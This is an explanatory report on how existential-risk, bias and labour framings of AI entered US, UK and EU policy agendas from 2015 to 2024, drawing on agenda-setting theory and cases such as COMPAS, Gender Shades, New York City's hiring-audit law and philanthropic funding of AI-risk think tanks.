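# How AI risk framings entered policy agendas, 2015 to 2024

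## Agenda-setting theory and the framings of AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) went from a specialist subject to a regular item of government business between 2015 and 2024. In 2015 hardly any country had a national AI strategy. By 2024 dozens did, governments had held summits on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, and the European Union had adopted a general law on AI. Officials repeatedly heard three warnings during this period: that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it, that it discriminates, and that it takes people's jobs or makes them worse. All three reached governments, mainly in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but some advanced further in the policy process than others, and they appeared in different kinds of document.

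Political scientists have long studied why officials take up some warnings and not others. The policy agenda is the set of issues that officials are seriously considering at a given time, and agenda-setting is the process by which issues get onto it or are left off. The agenda is always short because ministers and legislators have limited time. Whether an issue gets onto it therefore depends a good deal on framing, which means describing the issue in a way that stresses some of its features and so suggests what the problem is and who should solve it.

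In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, an essay for people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, Perry and Uuk (2019) describe two ways to see access for disabled passengers. If officials see it as a transport problem, they can buy some adapted vans. If they see it as a civil rights problem, they have to make costly changes to the buses and subways that everyone else uses. More information does not settle which description is right. Perry and Uuk cite the policy scholar Nikolaos Zahariadis's example that research can establish how AIDS spreads, but not whether AIDS is a health, educational, political or moral issue. Testing can likewise establish how capable an AI system is, but not whether the system is a matter for the security services, the equality regulator or the employment department.

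### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known theory of agenda-setting is the Multiple Streams Framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon adapted it from the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen of how loosely run organisations make decisions. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making decisions move through an organisation separately, so somebody may start with a favourite solution and spend years looking for a problem it fits.

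Kingdon sorted the activity around government into three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete to be recognised as problems. Officials learn about these conditions from indicators such as the unemployment rate, feedback on existing programmes, and sudden events such as disasters. The political stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and changes of government or of seats in the legislature.

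In the extracts that make up the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon describes the policy stream, where solutions develop, as a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts. They try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, which they amend and float again. Kingdon called this process, which often takes years, "softening up". He compared it to natural selection in a "primeval soup", where many ideas float around, some combine and most fade.

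In Kingdon's account, a proposal survives only if it is technically feasible, meaning that it would work and that officials could carry it out, and acceptable under prevailing values. Perry and Uuk add its budgetary and political cost. They also mention a 2012 proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for a limited AI that would watch the whole world and stop anyone from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. That idea seems unlikely to pass either of Kingdon's tests, however serious the danger.

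An issue advances when someone joins the streams, a step Kingdon called coupling. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes the policy window as an often fleeting chance for coupling. Policy entrepreneurs are the individuals or groups who do it. They invest time, money or reputation in tying their preferred solution to a problem that officials already care about. They have to prepare early. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that once attention lurches to a problem, it is too late to produce a new solution. If that is right, it matters a great deal who had a draft ready before AI became front-page news.

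The US response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how problems, solutions and politics combine in Kingdon's theory. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Part of the solution already existed, because Congress had created a trust fund for oil-spill costs in 1986 but had not given it the authorisation it needed to operate. The spill supplied the problem, but it did not produce a law by itself, as the US ocean agency NOAA explains in *It Took More Than the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (2015). In June 1989 there were three more spills within 24 hours, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel, and over the following year further accidents spilled another 8 million gallons along the US coast. By August 1990 there was enough political support for Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act unanimously.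 The act made spillers pay for the clean-up and the damage, and it allowed the trust fund to operate. NOAA does not identify who kept up support for the fund between 1986 and 1990, but a historian applying Kingdon's theory would look for that person.

The framework fits many cases, which is both its attraction and the main complaint against it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on his theory, but only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied, tested or examined it. An earlier review of the field criticized scholars for sharing Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing definitions. So saying that "a window opened" for AI in 2023 explains little without naming the problem, the solution and the change in politics.

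### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the sudden push that brings a problem to notice. He applied it to crises and disasters, but also to a powerful symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. The disaster-policy scholar Thomas Birkland thought this too broad and proposed a stricter definition, and he restated the argument two decades later (Birkland, 2018). DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) set out his criteria in *During Disaster*. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and people must be able to reasonably call it harmful or see in it the possibility of future harm. The harm must be one that falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same moment. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in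 advance how much attention one will draw.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill easily passes Birkland's test, but many people are surprised that COVID-19 does not. DeLeo and colleagues point out that experts had expected a pandemic, and that COVID-19 unfolded slowly and had no geographical limits. It still dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. An event can therefore fail Birkland's test and still matter enormously if it gains attention in another way, such as through rising case numbers. The researchers concede that the boundary is blurred, since the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic grew so fast that they affected officials much as a sudden shock would.

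Studies of AI often define focusing events more loosely than Birkland does. Perry and Uuk's example is the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, explicitly adopts a broader working definition than Birkland's, with categories for games, technical advances and expressions of concern by experts. The AlphaGo match was sudden and public, but it injured nobody. One could argue that it revealed the possibility of future harm, which Birkland's wording allows, but it would be hard to name the community at risk. Under the looser definition, almost any news story that came before a policy can be mistaken for its cause.

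Even a real disaster does not determine what officials do next. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field, but that organised groups often worked afterwards to widen the issue or contain it. School shootings in the United States take up much of the agenda but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. The series of oil spills in 1989 and 1990 fits this pattern.

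### Long calm, short bursts and the choice of venue

Kingdon's streams describe well how an issue arrives, but they are less help in explaining why so little happens the rest of the time. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their theory of punctuated equilibrium around that contrast, arguing that policy usually changes in small steps and occasionally changes sharply. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, begin their explanation with limited attention. A president or a congress can deal with only a few big issues at once, so government leaves thousands of others to small communities of specialists who work out of public view. Where a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly.

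A policy monopoly rests on a policy image, a simple public understanding of the subject that ties it to widely held values. For years, a closed circle of specialists ran American nuclear power while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Opponents then linked it to danger and environmental damage, newcomers felt entitled to intervene, and the monopoly began to collapse. In such periods, attention attracts more attention, and a modest event can have large effects. Public attention later fades, but any new agencies and rules remain.

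Baumgartner and Jones also stress the choice of venue, the institution where an issue is contested. Each venue has its own participants, language and limits, so a campaign that fails in one can succeed in another. American states, for example, sometimes act on a problem that has stalled at the federal level. Venues for AI include city councils, state legislatures, courts, regulators, national parliaments, the EU institutions and international summits. A framing that seems out of place to a civil rights regulator may suit a summit of foreign ministers, and vice versa.

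Another criticism, made by Khan, Smith and Meyer (2025) in *The Kingdon-Khan Model*, is that Kingdon underrated the media, public opinion and social movements. He wrote that the media were "sometimes important in magnifying movements that have already started elsewhere", and he doubted that public opinion was often well enough formed to affect a debate among specialists. Khan and colleagues propose adding a fourth, "social" stream for these forces. The criticism seems fair, but the remedy is unproven because they illustrate the stream with Black Lives Matter and the pro-Palestinian movement without testing whether a four-stream model predicts anything that the three-stream model misses. For AI, it is better to treat it as an open empirical question whether newspapers and voters moved before or after lawmakers.

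### The framings

Existential-risk framing describes AI as a possible cause of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used this framing in September 2023 when she read to the European Parliament from a statement by AI researchers and company heads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

Bias framing describes AI as a source of discrimination against groups of people. In its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House science office told Americans in 2022, "You should not face discrimination by algorithms."

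Labour framing describes AI as a threat to jobs, pay or working conditions. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden warned against workplace uses of AI that "worsen job quality".

These three framings competed with two others that treat AI mainly as something to expand. Innovation framing presents AI as a source of growth and productivity. Schiff quotes the US National Science and Technology Council, which in 2019 called federal research spending "critical to promoting and protecting American innovation and international leadership". The phrase "international leadership" also suggests competition framing, which presents AI as a contest between states, above all the United States and China. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, expressed this framing more bluntly in 2020 when it wrote that "U.S. competitors may have fewer moral, legal,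 or ethical qualms" about military AI.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the field differently, into believers in existential risk, "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible, and critical scholars who stress present harms such as racial bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Grouping present harms together makes sense for the texts the paper analyzes, one manifesto-style document from each camp, but it hides differences that matter when studying government. Discrimination already had a body of civil rights law and regulators to enforce it, while job losses involve employment ministries, unions and arguments about retraining or welfare, so a government can easily act on one and ignore the other.

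### How far a framing can get

A framing can reach government through a speech, an official report, the agreed text of a summit, a bill or a binding law. The later forms in this list do not always show more commitment than the earlier ones. A speech commits an official to very little, while a report has to get past an agency's reviewers and a summit text needs the agreement of every government that signs it. But a bill in the US Congress needs only one willing member to introduce it, so it may show less commitment than a report does. Members introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on bias, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and it did not pass in any of those years.

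Framings also change as they move between levels. Von der Leyen spoke of extinction, but seven weeks later she and the governments at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not use the word extinction.

Political scientists distinguish an idea's arrival on the policy agenda from its adoption. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption as officials selecting one idea from among its rivals and formally making it policy. Baumgartner and colleagues regard a place on the agenda as necessary but not sufficient for major change, because opponents often weaken reforms when decisions are made. An explanation that is right about one stage can therefore be wrong about the other. The publicity around AI in 2023 may well explain a speech that year, but it cannot explain the parts of the EU's AI Act that the European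 Commission had published in draft by April 2021.

### What a count of mentions can show

Much of the evidence about these framings comes from content analysis, which systematically counts how often given ideas or framings appear in texts. A researcher picks a set of documents and writes a codebook that defines each framing. Coders then read the documents and tag each passage that fits a definition. Ideally, at least two people code the same passages so that the researcher can measure how often they agree. Researchers report the results either as the share of documents that mention a framing or as the framing's share of all tagged passages. These measures can give very different impressions, because a long report that mentions a framing in only one sentence still counts toward the first.

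The codebook and the choice of documents determine much of what a study can find. Schiff coded 63 US federal documents by himself, so he could not report agreement between coders. He used three broad frames: innovation, geopolitics and ethics. A count of the ethics frame does not by itself distinguish worry about discrimination from worry about extinction. His documents also came mostly from the executive branch, which leaves out hearings, lobbying and private meetings.

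Done well, content analysis can establish which framings officials used, when each appeared, and which solutions they mentioned alongside it, but it does not establish influence. Officials may borrow fashionable words for a decision they made for other reasons. If a company persuades a ministry to leave a subject out of a report, there is nothing to count. Several measures of attention can also rise together, making it hard to tell which one drove the others. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how, in the United States in the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose at once. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with decades of data, the researchers could not identify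 a primary cause. Studies that track the order of events can narrow the possibilities, experiments can test whether a message changes minds, and the wording of statutes shows what made it into law.

### Five explanations

There are five main explanations of how the risk framings reached governments. The first is that researchers and civil rights groups documented biased systems and took the evidence to regulators and legislators until officials treated discrimination as a standard example of AI harm. The second is that a network of philanthropists, researchers and policy staff spent years building acceptance of the idea of existential risk, and had people and proposals close to government when interest rose. The third is that events, chiefly the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the open letters of 2023, created an opportunity for whoever was prepared. The fourth, put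 forward by critics of the industry, is that AI companies steered officials towards distant dangers and towards rules the companies could accept. The fifth is that governments already wanted economic growth and an advantage over rival states, and took up the risks they could fit to those aims.

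## The case that researchers and civil rights groups put bias on the agenda

The first explanation starts with researchers, who tested automated systems on different groups of people and published error rates that others could check. Civil rights groups tied those numbers to discrimination, which American law already forbade, and journalists found people the systems had harmed. When legislators took an interest, the same researchers and groups could propose audits, impact assessments (written analyses of a system's likely effects on people) or outright bans. On this view, legislation on bias passed before ChatGPT existed, in San Francisco in 2019 and New York City in 2021, because its advocates had already done the slow work that Kingdon called softening up.

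### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known early measurement of bias was an analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48 per cent of white defendants.

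Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test, because a judge needs to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend. Of the defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of those who were Black and 59 per cent of those who were white reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with an identity that holds for any tool of this kind:

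false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people rated risky who go on to reoffend (Northpointe's measure), and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. In Broward County, p was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With the county's figures, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 per cent, which match ProPublica's apart from rounding. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result in 2016.

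No further test could settle whether COMPAS was fair, because the two sides wanted different kinds of equality. Despite this dispute, officials took the warning about bias seriously. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's analysis in *State v. Loomis*. The court still allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but it required warnings alongside the scores, including one that they might overrate the risk that minority offenders would reoffend.

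### Gender Shades and the facial recognition bans

*Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was harder to dispute. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and ran them through commercial software that classifies people by gender. Overall accuracy was 88 to 94 per cent, but error rates varied widely by gender and skin type.

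| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The most direct effect was on the companies. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to about 1.5 per cent.

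Guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying a suspect, so the study did not show that police software was biased. Other tests gave more direct evidence. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for police work. In December 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, reported that many identification algorithms produced far more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

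San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had already voted 8 to 1, in May 2019, to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. In the ordinance's findings, the supervisors warned that the technology "will exacerbate racial injustice", which put the bias framing into a binding law. They also objected to continuous government monitoring, which would be a problem even if the software made no mistakes. The ban was one part of a wider ordinance on surveillance equipment, and the ACLU had been promoting model legislation of that type since 2016. Research on bias strengthened the case for the ban, but the ban itself came from a privacy campaign that had started earlier.

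### Robert Williams and the Dutch benefits scandal

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry still from the shop's video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The *New York Times* reported his story on 24 June 2020, too late to have prompted that summer's restrictions on the technology. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on sales to the police two weeks earlier, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and Boston's council voted for a ban on the day the story appeared.

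The clearest change came in Detroit, where the city paid Williams $300,000 under a June 2024 settlement and its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Advocates elsewhere kept using the case, and Schiff and Schiff (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) included it among the stories in their experiment with state legislators.

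The Dutch scandal was far larger. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check, and one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. Algorithms were only part of the reason, as the committee mostly blamed a harsh law and the officials and judges who applied it without mercy.

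Later Dutch measures dealt with algorithms directly. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and the government opened a public register of algorithms in 2022. The case for crediting the childcare benefits scandal with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules is weaker, because the European Commission had already outlined a risk-based approach in February 2020.

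Neither case fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. Williams's arrest was sudden, but the public did not learn of it until five months later, and the harm in the Dutch case built up over years. Both were more like accumulated evidence that advocates could cite when an opportunity arose.

### Congress and the White House

In Washington, the bias framing produced documents more easily than laws. The 2019 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to require large companies to assess their automated systems for accuracy, bias and privacy risks, and to reasonably address what they found. In 2022, the sponsors rewrote the bill around "critical decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, and added a public repository of information about the systems. The 2023 bill largely repeated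 that text. The proposal became more detailed over time, as Kingdon would expect, but it never won a majority.

The executive branch was also slow to adopt the framing. In his study of federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020, Schiff found much general language about ethics but very few references to events or indicators of social harm. Most of the events and indicators officials cited concerned economic growth or rivalry with other countries. Privacy, transparency and trust received more attention than fairness and inequality. These findings are hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because COMPAS and *Gender Shades* were both well known by 2018. If evidence and advocacy were enough, they should have influenced those documents more.

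After Biden took office in 2021, the White House science office hired Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, two computer scientists who had published an early method for detecting discrimination by algorithms. Both helped write the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which made protection from algorithmic discrimination one of its five principles. The researchers' influence here was very direct, but it depended on a change of government.

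### How New York City came to require bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 followed an earlier attempt to regulate the city's own agencies. According to *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), the council passed a law requiring a task force to survey the agencies' automated decisions, but that law did not apply directly to private companies. In early 2020 Laurie Cumbo, the council's majority leader, introduced the bill that became Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants.

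Much of the evidence for the problem came from outside New York. CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring* mentions errors in facial recognition, as well as a recruitment tool that Amazon had built from ten years of mostly male CVs. The tool marked down applications that contained the word "women", and Amazon scrapped it without using it. Most applicants in New York did not know that software was screening them, so a local victim would have been hard to find. The pandemic made the issue more urgent, as unemployment in the city was in double digits. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the council's technology committee that the bill could not be more timely. She pointed out that members of minority groups were losing jobs and struggling to find new ones.

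Civil rights groups also had a solution ready. In July 2020 New America's Open Technology Institute and 25 other technology and civil rights organisations had published principles under which hiring software should be explainable, related to the job, and audited. But the institute told the committee that Cumbo's bill would create an ineffective auditing regime, and asked it to amend or reconsider the bill.

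In the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), twelve groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the New York Civil Liberties Union, praised Council Member Cumbo for taking up the issue but said they could not support the bill as drafted. A later coalition of labour and civil society groups, in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, wanted a complete moratorium on the tools instead of audits.

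Some companies that sold hiring software were among the bill's warmest supporters. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported that Pymetrics, a New York firm that assessed applicants through online games, had lobbied for it. Pymetrics already published fairness audits, so the law would favour it over rivals that didn't. HireVue, which runs video interviews, also welcomed the bill, and the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce did not expect it to burden employers.

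The council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 on 10 November 2021, in the last weeks of its term. The mayor's office helped with a "message of necessity", which lets the council skip its usual waiting period, but Mayor Bill de Blasio let the bill become law without his signature. Selvena Brooks-Powers later said she had voted for it as a chance for "real progress on racial equity in hiring", according to HR Brew's *NYC’s bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* (2023).

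By then the text had changed considerably. Twenty organisations, most of them disability rights groups, had written to Cumbo in February 2021. Their letter, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), shows that the draft audit still covered every group protected by the city's civil rights law. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires an audit covering only race, ethnicity and sex. The draft had also regulated the sale of tools, but the final law regulates their use. Even New York City Council's (2021) announcement for the vote described a ban on sales.

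| Issue | What advocates asked for | What the law says |
|---|---|---|
| Groups covered by the audit | All protected groups, including disabled people | Race, ethnicity and sex |
| Auditor | An independent third party | An independent auditor |
| Who is responsible | Vendors and employers | Employers and employment agencies |
| Decisions covered | A wider range of employment decisions | Screening for hiring and promotion |
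| If a tool proves biased | Liability and a public "banned list" | No consequence under this law |
| Lawsuits | A new right to sue | No new right, but existing rights remain |
| Notice to applicants | Before the tool is used | At least ten business days before |

The advocates won some provisions, including an independent auditor and early notice, but lost on the points that would have cost employers most. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told O'Brien that the bill had been "watered down".

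The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the law further when it wrote the detailed rules after the vote. The law applies only to a tool used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's definition, the tool's score must be the only factor, outweigh every other single factor, or overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions. An employer can therefore avoid the law by saying that its recruiters give the score a little less weight.

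For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments from the final round of rule-making and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. In the comments, civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" condition, while industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the department kept it. Some interviewees said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral, but the rule's final wording supports their account of who got what they wanted.

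### Does a weak law count?

Critics of the first explanation can point out that very few employers seem to obey the law, which took effect in July 2023 after two delays. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers that autumn as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

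The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It also makes the published results hard to trust. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

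Later counts found more audits, but still few. By early November 2024 Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. These audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the Comptroller's reasons. Even perfect enforcement would have limits, because a company can comply by publishing an audit with terrible results. A spokesperson for the department told Axios, in *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023), that the law does not require any specific action in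 response to an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Defenders of the explanation have a good reply: getting an issue onto the agenda is a different achievement from getting the department to enforce a law. In 2015 no city council was debating the impact ratios of hiring software. Six years later New York's council passed a law on them by a large majority.

But the reply does not address what happened before the vote. Businesses put up little resistance to the bill, partly because it required so little of them, and several of the groups that had made bias a public issue opposed it as drafted. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that researchers and advocates identified the problem and supplied the idea of audits, while a sympathetic legislator and companies that stood to gain did much of the coupling, on terms that many advocates disliked.

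Local Law 144 is still in force in late 2026, and the department has become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the FTC and has a larger budget and more staff. The forecast covers the department's work in general, so it does not show that employers now publish more audits.

Illinois went further than New York City by amending its Human Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions. The amendments also require notice when employers use AI. They took effect in January 2026, according to employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026).

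Colorado's AI act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was broader still. It required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas including jobs, housing, lending and health care, and required most users to carry out impact assessments. Fairness advocates had promoted these remedies for years, and this time the law made them enforceable. Unlike New York's bill, the act met resistance. Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it, technology companies pressed for changes, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026.

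## The case that a funded expert network put extinction on the agenda

According to the second explanation, people who feared that AI might end humanity used long preparation to make up for having no victims to point to and nothing to measure. Campaigners against biased software, by contrast, could cite published error rates and people like Robert Williams. Over two decades, a small network of philosophers, computer scientists and donors developed arguments, founded institutes and trained people to work in government. On this view, the extinction warnings of 2023 grew out of that work, though they seemed sudden to people who had missed it.

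Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the network back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI that could match people at any mental task. Five years later it turned to the dangers, after its staff realised that such a system could cause enormous harm, even extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom established the worry as an academic subject at Oxford and brought it to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the later money and many recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

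### Early warnings and cool replies, 2015 to 2018

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. The open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction, which probably helped it attract thousands of signatures, including from leading AI researchers. A chronology of the debate in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the letter and Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the institute for a research programme. In the summer of 2015 the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams.

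The institute's next big meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, went further and produced 23 principles, each backed by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted on it. One principle called for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. California's legislature endorsed all the principles, including this one, in August 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit, though its resolution was not binding.

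In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and urged them to regulate it before a disaster instead of after one. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said he was surprised to hear Musk call for rules before anyone knew what the rules would have to deal with. Musk replied that government should first learn as much as it could.

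The White House had already considered long-term fears about AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016). In that report, the National Science and Technology Council agreed with industry experts that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term fears "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do much the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, namely address present safety and security problems and fund research. But the companion plan for federal research called for work on how to keep control of systems that rewrite their own software.

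European politicians were no more alarmed. In 2016, the British House of Commons science committee wanted a standing commission on AI but thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules. Two years later, a House of Lords committee focused on data, algorithmic bias, jobs and health care. In the European Parliament, Mady Delvaux warned in her 2016 draft report on robotics that AI could threaten humanity's ability to "ensure the survival of the species". The resolution the Parliament adopted in February 2017 dropped that warning but kept the possibility of AI one day surpassing human intellect.

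By 2018 officials had heard the extinction argument, often from famous people, and had mostly treated it as a topic for research. This counts against any version of the explanation that relies on good arguments and celebrity alone. Defenders can reply that officials take years to get used to a new idea, and that the network's next step was to get much closer to government.

### Grants to CSET and RAND

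In 2019, Perry and Uuk wrote openly that people working on AI risk would need a strategy for getting "the right people into the right places". They also suggested that working on near-term AI issues could give someone the contacts and standing needed to work on existential risk later. Uuk later worked on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. Neither spoke for a donor, but the largest donor in the field was already acting on a similar idea.

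That donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. By 2023 it had made $330 million in grants to reduce AI risk, according to Campos and Schiff. These are some of the grants that critics of the network cite most often:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
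|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | General support |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the think tank |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| Horizon fellowship | 2022 | Almost $3 million | First class of fellows |
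| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology work |

CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The table uses Open Philanthropy's own figure for the August 2021 grant, which is lower than the $42 million reported by The Hoya, the university's student newspaper. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former military appeals judge and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Another founding member, Ben Buchanan, later became President Biden's special adviser on AI.

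Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and that good advice could correct this. But it listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring about premature, harmful regulation. Given this worry, it was evidently not following a fixed plan to get AI licensed, although it may have changed its mind as the technology improved.

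CSET's director in 2021, Dewey Murdick, told The Hoya that its second round of funding validated its model, and said, "We've actually been impacting how things are going." He had good reason to believe this, but also to want his donors to believe it. CSET had by then published more than 120 reports, on subjects including military AI and robotics patents. Most of the reports were ordinary security analysis, and a reader could find much of it useful without believing that AI might cause extinction.

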